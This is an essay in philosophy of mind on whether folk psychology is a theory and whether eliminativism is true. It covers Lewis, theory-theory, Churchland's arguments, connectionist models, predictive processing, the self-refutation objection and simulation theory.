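Lewis says he is reporting what everybody knows about the mind, but he did not survey anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he assumes common sense defines mental states by what causes them and what they cause. That definition is also his own philosophical conclusion, which seems to have shaped his choice of platitudes. Ordinary people might think of a belief as a state of an immaterial soul, or think that what matters about pain is how it feels. Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, doubt that causes and effects can capture how experiences feel.

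Lewis partly concedes the point. He calls it a "working hypothesis" that words for mental states mean what they would mean if someone had introduced them in a theory, as in Sellars's myth, and says he has not tested it. His one piece of evidence is that the platitudes seem almost true by definition. It would be odd to say that someone was in pain but that pain has none of the causes or effects people think it has. If the platitudes defined the words, that would explain the oddity.

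Lewis's method can also work with a different list of platitudes. He allows that some platitudes may have other forms, and the terms he leaves in place can be of any kind that people already understand. If most people think that beliefs belong to a soul, we can add this to the list. The objection then shows that someone should survey what people think, not that the definition has the wrong form.

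But the list affects how easily the theory could be refuted. If the soul is one item among many, its absence would lower belief's score by one point out of a large total. If people regard it as essential, the discovery that brain states do all the causing would show that there are no beliefs, even if K and L behaved exactly as in the first world. All ten platitudes above are about causes and effects, which makes them easier for brain states to satisfy. We could find out what people regard as essential by describing the two worlds to them and asking whether anyone in either world believes anything.

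### Where the theory comes from, and whether people could give it up

Lewis's definition belongs to the external reading of folk psychology. Psychologists who defend theory-theory usually use the internal reading, and they disagree about where the theory in the head comes from and what form it takes. Their answers matter here because people can be unable to stop using a theory even if it is false.

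Some theory-theorists think the theory is inborn. Scholl and Leslie (1999), in *Modularity, Development and ‘Theory of Mind’*, say that all normal humans can interpret behaviour in terms of mental states, and that this ability seems to appear in early childhood. Alan Leslie and others attribute it to a module, a mechanism in the mind that does one kind of job and draws on only limited information from elsewhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, Leslie's module takes in information about people's behaviour and produces descriptions with four parts: a person, an attitude, something in the world that the attitude concerns, and a content. If a mother holds a banana to her ear, her child might form the description that Mother is pretending, of this banana, that it is a telephone.

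People could probably not give up an inborn theory of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's background knowledge does not update such modules. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, still sees one as longer. A neuroscientist who had proved that there are no beliefs might still think that Anna believed someone was at the door. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and almost all of them described the shapes as having motives and purposes, though they presumably did not think that triangles have motives. The study suggests that people describe things in this way whether or not they think the description is true, but it does not show that the habit is inborn.

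Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny doubt that any module for understanding people could be closed to outside information, because readers of detective stories use many kinds of remote facts to decide whether a character is telling the truth. Peter Carruthers replies that a module can get facts from other parts of the mind when it needs them. This seems enough to answer the objection, and it would not make the theory easier to give up, since a module could use a new fact about footprints without being able to change the principles it applies in every case.

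Cecilia Heyes agrees that adults have a specialised mechanism but thinks they acquire it from their culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the mechanism she describes to the ability to read print, which children learn from other people and which natural selection could not have produced directly. If she is right, people in some cultures may not share Lewis's platitudes. An adult might still be unable to give up the theory, just as a fluent reader cannot see a familiar word as mere shapes. But a community that thought the theory false could stop teaching it, and later generations might grow up without it.

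Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and Andrew Meltzoff hold that children work out the theory as scientists do. Children predict what people will do, notice when they are wrong, and either adjust the theory or replace it once enough evidence builds up against it. In Wellman's view, children replace their theory at about the age of four, when they move from treating thoughts as copies of the world to understanding that thoughts can misrepresent it. People could give up belief and desire more easily on this version of theory-theory than on the others, since every child has already given up an earlier theory.

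The fact that billions of children have tested the theory and kept it doesn't show that beliefs exist, because children test it only against what people say and do. In the second world above, people say and do the same things as in the first, so children there would arrive at the same theory even though it would be false. An adult would need to know about the brain to see what was wrong with the theory, and would probably also want a better one before giving it up.

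Maibom and Godfrey-Smith think people use models rather than laws. If so, a person might have a general model in which beliefs and desires lead to actions, and fill it in to predict what Fred will do when he finds the café closed. She can add detail when she needs it, for example by letting beliefs come in degrees. Maibom argues that this explains how people adapt their understanding to particular cases. If she learned that the model was false, she might have little reason to stop using it, just as engineers go on using models of frictionless surfaces because the results are close enough. She could stop claiming that beliefs exist and still use the model to make predictions. Daniel Dennett similarly treats talk of beliefs as a stance that people adopt for quick predictions, and he regards beliefs as no more and no less real than centres of gravity.

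### A theory of mind as a programming language

Theory-theorists have mostly described the theory in ordinary prose, so it is unclear what the theory includes. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose that a theory of mind is a small programming language for thinking about people. Their example is memo, which researchers already use to build models of social reasoning. Its vocabulary includes "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". On their view, thinking about a social situation is like writing a program in such a language.

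One of their programs is about Ali, who chooses a bar to visit after work. He likes good bars but does not want to walk far, so the probability that he chooses bar *b* is proportional to exp(quality(*b*) − distance(*b*)). Zoe wants to meet him but does not know which bar he will choose. A careless programmer might write that Zoe picks her bar according to where Ali actually is. Memo rejects this program with an error message, because Zoe does not have that information. A similar program in WebPPL, a more general language, runs without an error and predicts that the two will almost certainly meet. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the theory's content lies in what the language makes impossible to write.

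The proposal distinguishes a theory from its applications. A model of Zoe looking for Ali applies a theory of mind, just as a diagram of the forces on one falling object applies Newtonian mechanics. The same language can describe any number of people and any depth of thoughts about thoughts, such as what Zoe thinks Ali thinks she will do.

It also suggests an answer to Currie and Sterelny's worry about how a specialised system could use general knowledge. In one demonstration, Travis buys a plane ticket to visit a friend who studies at one of the University of California campuses. Because memo has no built-in information about campuses or planes, a large language model supplied facts about the campuses and travel in California and wrote the program. From this, memo inferred which campuses he was likely to be flying to.

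Different theories of mind can be expressed as different languages. Without "thinks" and "observes", the language memo can still describe what people know and want, but not what they falsely believe. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a three-year-old's theory may be something like this. The example only illustrates the idea, since they assume that three-year-olds cannot represent false beliefs.

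Treating folk psychology as a language may not protect it from refutation in the way Stich and Ravenscroft thought a set of mere rules would. A language is neither true nor false, but memo is built on the assumption that people act on what they know, think and want. A programmer could not use those words to accurately describe a world where nobody is in any such state, though she could describe it in a general-purpose language such as Python. If human minds work in a similar way, a person could use her general abilities to understand and even accept the claim that there are no beliefs, while her specialised language went on describing everyone in terms of beliefs.

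The paper gives worked examples rather than evidence that the brain contains anything like memo. Researchers designed memo to model how people reason about one another, so its agreement with everyday judgements does not show that those judgements are true.

### Applying the theory to oneself

Most theory-theorists say that Anna uses a theory to know what she thinks, even if she feels that she doesn't need one, and that her friend applies the same theory to her.

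Some of the evidence comes from experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, factors such as the number of bystanders in an emergency influenced participants without their knowing it. When asked to explain their actions, they confidently gave sensible but incorrect reasons. In a related experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows described the situation in general terms to other people and asked them to predict how participants would react. The predictions were statistically identical to the participants' reports about themselves, and just as inaccurate. This suggests that both groups relied on the same everyday ideas about what influences people.

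These results are about the causes of behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people have direct and nearly certain knowledge of what they are thinking, but not of the processes that lead to it. So Anna could be wrong about why she got up but still right that she thinks someone is there.

Carruthers goes further and argues that the system we use to interpret other people also receives a person's own perceptions, mental images and inner speech, but not her judgements or decisions. It has to work those out, very quickly and without her noticing. On this account, Anna hears the words "someone's there" in her head, perhaps notices that she is getting up, and concludes that she thinks there is a visitor, though it seems to her that she simply knows what she thinks.

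Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think that people detect their own beliefs more directly, through a separate mechanism. It copies the content of a belief, puts "I believe that" in front, and stores the result as a further belief. In support, they cite evidence that children can say what they know before they can say what others know. Critics ask how the mechanism distinguishes beliefs from desires. If each kind of state has its own mechanism, damage to the one for beliefs should sometimes leave a person able to report her desires but not her beliefs, which critics find implausible.

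The encyclopedia presents this mechanism as a reply to eliminativism, because an everyday theory of the mind could not distort the mechanism's reports. This reply seems insufficient. A mechanism that puts "I believe that" in front of whatever it copies may show that Anna is in some state. But on Lewis's definition, whether that state is a belief depends on its causes and effects, which Anna cannot learn from the label.

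Even if introspection were infallible by definition, that would not guarantee that anyone has beliefs. Lewis considers making it a compulsory part of the theory that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is. If the state that usually counts as believing one is in pain then occurred without the state that usually counts as pain, Lewis says, the person would be in no mental state at all, and so would have no mistaken belief.

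In both worlds described earlier, Anna says "I think someone's at the door" with complete confidence. She may hear the words in her head first, but so does an actor silently rehearsing a line he doesn't believe. Her report is true in the first world and false in the second, and she cannot tell by introspection which world she is in.

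## Arguments that the theory is false, and the replies

If folk psychology is a theory, we can test it as we would any other, by asking how much it explains, whether it has improved, and how well it fits with the rest of science. Churchland did this in 1981 and thought that it did badly in all three respects. His argument has five steps:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could be false however obvious it seems.
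2. It explains almost nothing about many important mental phenomena.
3. It has hardly improved in 2,500 years.
4. Its categories show no sign of fitting into the physical sciences, which explain more and more of human behaviour.
5. A theory with all these faults is a serious candidate for elimination.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that there are no beliefs. Churchland calls folk psychology "quite probably" false, but he says the facts so far only require people to take its elimination seriously.

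### Gaps in the theory

Churchland thinks folk psychology doesn't explain sleep, mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, or how people find the right memory so quickly. He also mentions skills, such as catching a fly ball on the run, which nobody could explain by listing the fielder's beliefs and desires.

Churchland's main example is learning. In folk psychology, learning something means acquiring and storing new propositional attitudes, such as beliefs. But Churchland argues that a baby must first learn how to form and store these attitudes, and she can't learn that by storing attitudes. He concludes that folk psychology could not explain the most basic kind of learning even in principle. Fodor would reject the premise about babies, since he thinks that thought has a sentence-like form from birth. Churchland mentions this response but rejects it, so his argument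 depends on his view of infants.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horgan and Woodward (1985) reply in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* that a theory can be incomplete without being radically false. This seems right, since a theory of the tides is not false merely because it leaves earthquakes unexplained. Churchland himself says that the gaps in folk psychology don't yet show that it is false, only that it is superficial.

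A theory of tides need not explain earthquakes, but memory is closer to the subject of folk psychology, since people often explain what someone does by what they remember. If the best account of memory had no place for stored beliefs, folk psychology would be wrong about memory, not just incomplete.

### Stagnation and other folk theories

Churchland argues that people use folk psychology to explain fewer things than they once did. They used to think that the wind could be angry and a river generous, but over the last two or three thousand years they have come to apply the theory only to people and the higher animals. Even in those cases, he says, they explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. He calls folk psychology a "degenerating" research programme, a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos for a line of theorising that has stopped making progress.

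The mistake about the wind is weak evidence of a mistake about people, because people have brains and can say what they are doing. John Greenwood, like Horgan and Woodward, thinks it is unfair to charge folk psychology with a lack of progress, because it has led to fruitful research in scientific psychology. Research on memory seems to support them. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) report that nearly all the older psychological models of memory for facts, apart from behaviourist ones, treated memories much as common sense does. Churchland could answer that scientists can do useful work with a false idea.

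Everyday psychology has also changed since Sophocles. Dewhurst, in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, points out that before the twentieth century few people thought that unconscious motives might guide behaviour, whereas now people talk about Freudian slips. Whether this change was an improvement depends on how much of Freud's theory is true.

A related argument is that folk theories of physics, biology and disease all turned out to be badly wrong. The mind is harder to understand than any of these subjects, so it would be surprising if the everyday theory of it were right.

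The argument from past errors of common sense makes it likely that folk psychology contains serious mistakes, but it doesn't make it nearly as likely that there are no beliefs. Churchland's examples of these errors include the ideas that a moving body soon comes to rest if no force acts on it, that a body's weight doesn't depend on other bodies, and that the sphere of the heavens turns daily. Only the last of these errors was about something that doesn't exist, since there are moving bodies and they do have weight.

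### The argument from success

The main argument for folk psychology is that people use it to predict one another's behaviour remarkably well. Patricia Kitcher, Fodor and others argue that the best explanation of this success is that folk psychology is roughly true and beliefs exist.

Eliminativists answer that false theories often look successful, especially to people who have no alternative. Supporters of phlogiston and vital spirits could also point to successes. Churchland suggests that people apply folk psychology where it works, interpret the results generously, and ignore the rest. He adds that alchemists had some control over their materials, but mostly because of practical skills they had learned as apprentices. Similarly, people might succeed in dealing with one another because they have experience of how people behave.

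Some predictions are easy to explain in this way. Dewhurst imagines a colleague who gets up from her desk and walks empty-handed to the office fridge. He can predict from her movements alone that she will open it. If he also knows that she is hungry and kind, that she thinks there is chocolate in the fridge, and that she knows he is hungry too, he can predict that she will take out some chocolate and offer him a piece. This second prediction is much harder to explain by experience of people at fridges. The argument from success is strongest in such cases, where the prediction depends on a combination of attitudes that may never have occurred before.

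An eliminativist therefore needs to explain how a false theory could do so well with such cases. Churchland sketches an explanation in which neuroscientists come to describe a brain's state as a set of "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, and find laws for how the solids move and change. Any sentence that a speaker confidently accepts would be a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, like a shadow on a wall. The sentence would carry information about the solid but leave most of it out. Talk of beliefs would then be useful even though, in his view, nothing in the brain obeyed the laws of folk psychology.

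But a defender of beliefs could accept nearly all of this. If the knock produces a solid in Anna's brain that projects onto "someone is at the door", and the solid helps to send her to the peephole, the defender could say that the solid is Anna's belief. Lewis's account allows for near-fits, so on that account the solid might well be her belief. The more an eliminativist uses inner states that resemble beliefs to explain why folk psychology succeeds, the weaker his reason for saying that there are no beliefs.

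### Alchemy and the brain

Churchland thinks folk psychology does worst on its fit with other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience give a connected account of what human beings are made of and how they move. Beliefs and desires play no part in it. He compares folk psychology's position with that of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

Beliefs seem to have parts in an order, as sentences do, since believing that the president dislikes terrorists is different from believing that terrorists dislike the president. Patricia Churchland argued that it is hard to see where such ordered parts could be in a brain, which works by electrical impulses and spreading activation.

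Functionalists, who think that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects rather than by its material, can reply that a computer's circuits don't look like the symbols in its program either. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural wiring is the wrong level at which to look for beliefs, just as circuitry is for symbols.

Churchland answers with a story about an alchemist. Some alchemists explained the properties of materials by four spirits: mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. The spirit mercury was supposed to make metals shine and melt. When modern chemistry finds no spirits, the alchemist in the story replies that "ensouled by mercury" only ever meant a functional state, the state of reflecting light, melting when heated, and so on. Many different materials can be in that state, so he claims that alchemy describes a level of organisation that chemists miss. Churchland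 thinks the same defence could save phlogiston or the four humours of medieval medicine. If it works for every failed theory, it is no evidence for folk psychology.

The story shows that people can't save beliefs just by calling them functional states. But functionalists can also accept that their description of these states might be false. Churchland grants that Fodor takes this position and holds that psychologists must find out by research which functional description fits people best. On this view, a bad match between beliefs and neurons doesn't settle whether beliefs exist, and neither does the possibility that they exist at a more abstract level. We have to study how human memory and reasoning are organised and see whether anything in them works as beliefs are supposed to.

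### Beliefs spread over a network

Ramsey and colleagues made the best-known attempt to say how the mind might be organised if there were no beliefs. They argue that if certain connectionist models of memory are correct, then propositional attitudes do not exist. They do not argue that the models are correct, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell. Someone who is certain that there are beliefs could accept the conditional and conclude that the models are wrong.

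Their argument depends on something they find in folk psychology and call propositional modularity. This is the assumption that beliefs are separate states, each with a content and each able to cause actions and other beliefs. For instance, a man might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He had to know about cars and refrigerators to form that belief, but he can lose it by itself.

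Another of their examples is Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she thinks she can do either there. People assume that there is a fact about which desire moved her. She may have gone only to talk to the assistant, even if she would have gone to send e-mail had he been away. People also assume that there is a fact about which beliefs someone used in an inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Clouseau may have used what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both.

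Many traditional models of memory fit this assumption. In one kind, each remembered fact has its own node in a network of labelled links, so a researcher can delete one fact without changing the rest, or check whether a search reached a particular fact.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, that works differently. It has 16 input units, four "hidden" units in the middle, and one output unit. They coded each sentence as a row of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. Training on 16 sentences, ten true and six false, adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences outside the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

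If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 connections. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, a number that raises or lowers its activity whatever the input. Many of these connections and biases contribute to every answer, and each helps to store many sentences, so no separate part of the network is the memory that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that memory played a role on a particular occasion. If Clouseau's memory were like this, it would make no sense to ask whether he used his belief about the hotel.

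They then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". It differs from Network A in many places, and no single difference is the memory that fish have eggs. This comparison may show less than it seems to, because training often starts from random connection strengths, and two networks trained on exactly the same sentences can then differ almost everywhere. A better test would be to train an already trained network on one more sentence and see how much changed.

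Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can generalise about. Networks A and B both store that information, as countless others could, but Ramsey and colleagues think that such networks share no feature that connectionists could describe and use in a law.

The argument applies only if a network like this models memory itself. If it models only the hardware on which a more traditional memory runs, beliefs could exist at the more abstract level. The networks are also toy models, as Ramsey and colleagues say, and critics doubted that anyone could train such a network on hundreds of thousands of facts. People can also learn where the keys are from a single remark, whereas a network of this kind needs retraining.

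### Looking for separate beliefs in the network

Some critics accepted the networks but thought that they did contain separate beliefs. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each sentence produces its own pattern, so the pattern might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although they rarely think about it.

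The belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the same connections underlie all these dispositions, so one cannot be active while another is inactive.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, deny this last step. They think the argument depends on the assumption that when the connections storing one item are active, every item stored in them is active, and they present a network as a counterexample.

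A network with only two connections shows why the assumption can fail. Suppose the connections have strengths 3 and 1, and the network multiplies each input by the strength of its connection and adds the results. The input (1, 1) gives 3 + 1 = 4, and the input (1, −1) gives 3 − 1 = 2. The network has stored two numbers, 4 and 2, and each depends on both connections. If we change both strengths to 2, the first input still gives 4 but the second now gives 0, so we have erased the stored 2 without changing the 4. Both connections carry a signal in response to (1, 1), but the difference between their strengths, which is the stored 2, does not affect the answer.

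So items can share all their connections and still be separate in the way that matters for the argument. This doesn't show that the items in Network A are separate, because its hidden units do more than add. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden scheme of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics have to show that one is likely. The dispute is partly about whether items that are separate only in this mathematical sense are separate enough to count as beliefs, even though no one could point to where in the network either one is.

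### How much folk psychology assumes

Other philosophers doubt that folk psychology includes propositional modularity. Terence Horgan and George Graham, and Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, think it is a theory but a very undemanding one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "austere". Roughly, Anna believes that someone is at the door if she is in a condition that leads her to act, speak and reason as someone with that belief would. How her brain does this is for scientists to discover. Daniel Dennett similarly found it odd to try to refute folk psychology by refuting Jerry Fodor, whose theory of sentence-like thoughts few ordinary people have heard of.

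On this reading, a person whose memory was like Network A could have beliefs. Eliminativism would still be possible but unlikely. Anna would presumably have no beliefs if she turned out to be a puppet whose every movement someone else worked out and controlled, but no one expects neuroscientists to discover that.

The example of Alice counts against the undemanding reading, because people care which of two motives led someone to act. Suppose an employer dismisses a woman who is often late and who has also reported him for fraud. A court may want to know whether he dismissed her because of the report, even if he would have dismissed her for lateness anyway. The court seems to assume that one motive can operate while the other does not.

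Horgan and his allies could say that a more detailed pattern of behaviour shows which motive the employer acted on, such as whether he fired her on the day he heard about the report, or had kept other people who were often late. Such facts often settle the question, but there may be cases where they don't and people would still insist that one motive was the real one. If there is no answer in those cases, folk psychology's assumption that there always is one is false. This would be a real but limited mistake, and the employer could still have wanted to be rid of her.

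Ramsey and colleagues would regard the mistake as more serious. But they admit that there is no general test for when a new theory's posits differ so much from the old theory's that the old ones don't exist. They call it a "judgment call". Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* adds that a failure to vindicate folk psychology would not show that it is false, since science leaves out weeds, and could leave out tables and chairs, without showing that there are none.

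### Predictions in place of beliefs and desires

A more recent challenge comes from predictive processing, a theory of the brain that Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy defend. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its errors, either by revising a prediction to fit the input or by moving the body so that the input fits the prediction. For instance, Anna's brain might predict that she will see who is at the door, and she would then make the prediction come true by walking to the peephole.

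Dewhurst doubts that such predictions are beliefs in the everyday sense. People usually say that someone either believes a thing or does not, whereas a predictive brain gives each possibility a probability. This difference seems small, because people also say that they are fairly sure of something or half expect it. Many of the brain's predictions also concern details, such as edges and gradients of light, that people would never mention in explaining an action. But a defender of beliefs needs only some of the predictions to resemble beliefs, and Hohwy suggests that more abstract predictions may. For example, when a cat walks behind an obstacle, its visible parts keep changing, and the brain can predict them by predicting a whole cat.

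Desires are harder to find in this theory, because a single kind of state, rather than separate beliefs and desires, both represents how things are and makes the body act. Karl Friston and colleagues say that their version involves no "desired consequences", and Clark suggests that expectations might replace desires altogether. Hohwy writes that the reduction of prediction error, rather than what the agent wants, drives action. If he is right, Anna may feel that she wants to know who is there, but that desire does not cause her to go to the peephole.

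This conclusion may not follow. Even if all the states are predictions, the brain gives up some of them when the input contradicts them, and holds on to others while the body changes the input to match. The second kind does much of what people expect a desire to do. We could say that desires are predictions of this kind, just as light is electromagnetic radiation, and Dewhurst considers a mild revision like this.

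He prefers to answer that people use talk of beliefs and desires to pick out broad patterns in behaviour, and never meant it to describe detailed states of the brain. He thinks the patterns are real, but that scientists should not look for them inside people's heads and should coin new terms for the states they do find there. Everyone else can go on talking about beliefs. This protects everyday talk from being refuted by predictive processing, whose truth he regards as an open empirical question. But it makes "she went because she thought someone was there" harder to understand. If Anna's belief is a pattern in her behaviour that includes her walk to the door, it is not clear how the belief could also have caused the walk.

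Paul Churchland's position may be closer to revision than the name "eliminative materialism" suggests. Tümkaya (2022), in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, reports that the Churchlands have said "revisionary materialism" would have been a more accurate label.

### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

Some philosophers think that we can reject eliminativism without waiting for any science, because nobody could coherently assert it. C. D. Broad raised a similar objection to an early form of the view in 1925, and Lynne Rudder Baker and Paul Boghossian developed the charge in later work. In a simple version, the argument goes as follows:

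1. Eliminativists assert that there are no beliefs.
2. To assert something, a person must believe it.
3. So eliminativists believe that there are no beliefs.
4. So there are beliefs, and eliminativism is false.

Liars assert things they don't believe, so the second step needs to be about sincere assertion. Even then, the argument doesn't show that the sentence "There are no beliefs" contradicts itself, since it was presumably true before there were any living things. The supposed problem is that sincerely asserting it makes it false.

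William Ramsey, Michael Devitt and others reply that the second step begs the question, because it is part of the everyday theory of what people do when they speak, and eliminativists reject that theory. Eliminativists will say that assertion, like everything else people now explain by beliefs, has some other explanation.

Churchland illustrates the reply with a parallel he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought a vital spirit distinguished living things from dead ones. One of them might have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit refutes himself, because if the denier is right, he has no vital spirit, so he is dead and his words are meaningless. This argument fails because it assumes the theory of life that the denier rejects.

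The parallel answers the charge of incoherence. However, while biologists can now explain how someone can be alive without vital spirit, eliminativists have no comparable account of how someone can assert something without beliefs. According to Tümkaya, Churchland conceded in 1998 that an eliminativist who states his view in everyday terms runs into conflicts of this kind. He took them as a sign of how deep the proposed change is, and thought that a new theory of the mind might let people deny the old one without conflict.

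Boghossian's version is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the reasons for denying that beliefs have content are equally good reasons for denying that sentences do. A sentence with no content has no truth conditions, meaning that nothing would make it true or false. But eliminativists say that folk psychology is false and want their own view to be true, so they seem to need the notion of truth that their arguments undermine.

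Devitt and Georges Rey reply that Boghossian also begs the question, because he assumes that the meaning of a sentence consists in its truth conditions. An eliminativist can reject this and look for another account of meaning. Devitt and Rey admit that finding one would be difficult, but they think this shows that eliminativism is implausible rather than incoherent.

In one of the scenarios Churchland described in 1981, scientists use their knowledge of the brain to design a new system of communication. Its strings of signs, which he calls *Übersatzen*, are neither true nor false but have some other virtue instead. Within two generations everyone uses the system, and ordinary language and propositional attitudes disappear together. But Churchland gives no example of an *Übersatz* and does not say what the other virtue is. Without such an account, eliminativists still have to use ordinary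 language to say that folk psychology is false, and they cannot yet explain what that language means without appealing to beliefs or truth.

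## Simulation theory: predicting others by using one's own mind

Churchland and most of his critics agree that people use a theory to understand one another, but they disagree about how good the theory is. Simulation theorists deny that people need a theory. They think Anna's friend can predict what she will do by using his own mind as a model of hers, without knowing any generalisations about how minds work.

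The idea is old. The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* quotes Kant, who wrote that to represent a thinking being to himself, he had to put himself in its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* dates the modern theory to 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper against theory-theory. Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989.

### How a simulation works

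Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, reject simulation theory, but they describe its mechanism in more detail than its early supporters did. In their analogy, an engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. She needs a little theory to decide which features of the plane to copy, but she doesn't have to calculate how the model will behave. *Imagining* the test would not help her unless she already knew a good deal about how planes behave, because there would be nothing to watch. Someone predicting what a person will do is better off, since he has a working human mind of his own to use as the model.

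Suppose that Anna's friend can see from his chair that the knocking comes from a loose shutter. Anna can't see the shutter, and he wants to know what she will do. According to simulation theory, he goes through roughly these steps:

1. He imagines Anna's situation: a knocking sound, a closed door and no view of the shutter.
2. He feeds a pretend belief that someone is at the door, and a pretend desire to know who it is, into the system that makes his own decisions. He keeps his real belief about the shutter out of it.
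3. The system treats these inputs as it would treat real ones, and decides to go and look.
4. The decision does not reach the parts of his mind that control movement, so he stays in his chair. Simulation theorists say that the system is running "off-line".
5. He attributes the decision to Anna, and expects her to get up.

He may notice only the expectation. It will usually be right if his decision-making works much like hers and he has chosen the right inputs.

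If theory-theory is correct, the friend reasons about Anna's mind, using the generalisation that people who want to know something usually go and look. If he simulates her instead, his reasoning in the third step is about a door and a visitor. The friend does not need the generalisation, because his own mind already works that way. He can also predict his own behaviour by simulation. In one of Gordon's examples, someone finds out what he would do if there were a burglar in the basement by pretending to believe that there is one.

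To explain an action, people would have to work backwards. Suppose a stranger comes up to a restaurant table and starts speaking a foreign language. The diners look for pretend beliefs and desires that would lead them to do the same. Perhaps he wants to ask them something and thinks they speak only that language, or he wants to impress them or make them laugh. Any of these would produce the same decision, so the diners cannot choose between them by simulation alone. If they know that he is dour, they can rule out the joke. Without such information, Goldman says, they assume that he is like them. Gordon says they settle for the explanation that requires the least pretending.

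### Whether simulation needs a theory after all

Daniel Dennett objected that pretending depends on theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much he knows about the physics of bridges. Pretending to be Anna might depend in the same way on a theory of minds. Goldman replied that some simulations are driven by a theory and others by a process. Nobody has a part that behaves like a bridge in the wind, so a person pretending to be a bridge has to rely on what he knows about bridges. A person pretending to be Anna can let his own decision-making run, and if it resembles hers, he doesn't need to know how either works.

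Stich and Nichols credit Jerry Fodor with pointing out a subtler possibility, that people might make their *own* decisions by applying a stored theory of decision. Someone who ran his decision-making off-line would then be using that theory too, so simulation and theory would not exclude each other. But this would give eliminativists little to attack, because if the stored theory only states which actions are best in which circumstances, it could be quite wrong without casting doubt on whether anyone has beliefs.

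Goldman defended simulation theory by noting that when philosophers try to state the laws of folk psychology, they produce only a few, which tend to be vague or inaccurate. He thought this would be strange if everyone used such laws all the time. Stich and Nichols reply that linguists have not managed to write a good grammar of a single language either, and nobody thinks that speakers use simulation to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

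Gordon cited chess players who say that they picture the board from the other side and choose a move as if the opposing pieces were theirs. These reports are weaker evidence for simulation than they seem, because what a person imagines while answering a question is a poor guide to the mechanism that produces the answer. Stich and Nichols say that almost all people, when asked how many windows their house has, imagine walking from room to room and counting. These people must still be using stored information about the house.

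Simplicity gives little support to either simulation theory or theory-theory until someone builds working models of both. Simulation theory reuses the decision-making system that people need anyway, but it requires some way to disconnect that system, feed it pretend inputs and treat its decisions as predictions. Theory-theorists can argue that their account reuses an existing mechanism too. People cannot predict the path of a thrown ball by simulating it, so they already need a mechanism for applying stored information, and it could also apply a theory of minds.

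### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Anna's friend seems to need some idea of what a decision is to attribute one to her, and some idea of belief to pretend that he believes something. Simulation theorists disagree about whether he needs these ideas and where he would get them.

Goldman accepts that he needs them. On his account, the friend notices by introspection that his simulation has ended in a decision to look, and projects the same kind of decision onto Anna. Michael (2009), in *What is Folk Psychology and Who Cares?*, explains that for Goldman mental concepts have an introspective component, which no account of a state's causes and effects can capture. The friend therefore understands what a belief is partly because he is aware of his own beliefs. This is close to John Stuart Mill's argument for the existence of other minds. Mill found that feelings came between changes in his body and his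 outward behaviour, and supposed that the same was true of other people. Wittgenstein and others criticised arguments of this kind.

Gordon wants to explain simulation without introspection or inference from oneself to others. He compares a person who simulates to an actor who becomes his character. In the friend's imagination, "I" comes to refer to Anna and "now" to the moment at which she has to decide. Within the pretence, it is a fact that someone is at the door, and he decides, as Anna, to go and look. He does not need to transfer the decision from himself to her, because in the pretence he is her. *Simulation Theory* objects that this describes what the friend imagines but not what he actually does, since he does not turn into Anna. To understand her mind, he must at some point judge that *she* is in a certain state, and being in that state himself, in imagination, is not such a judgement.

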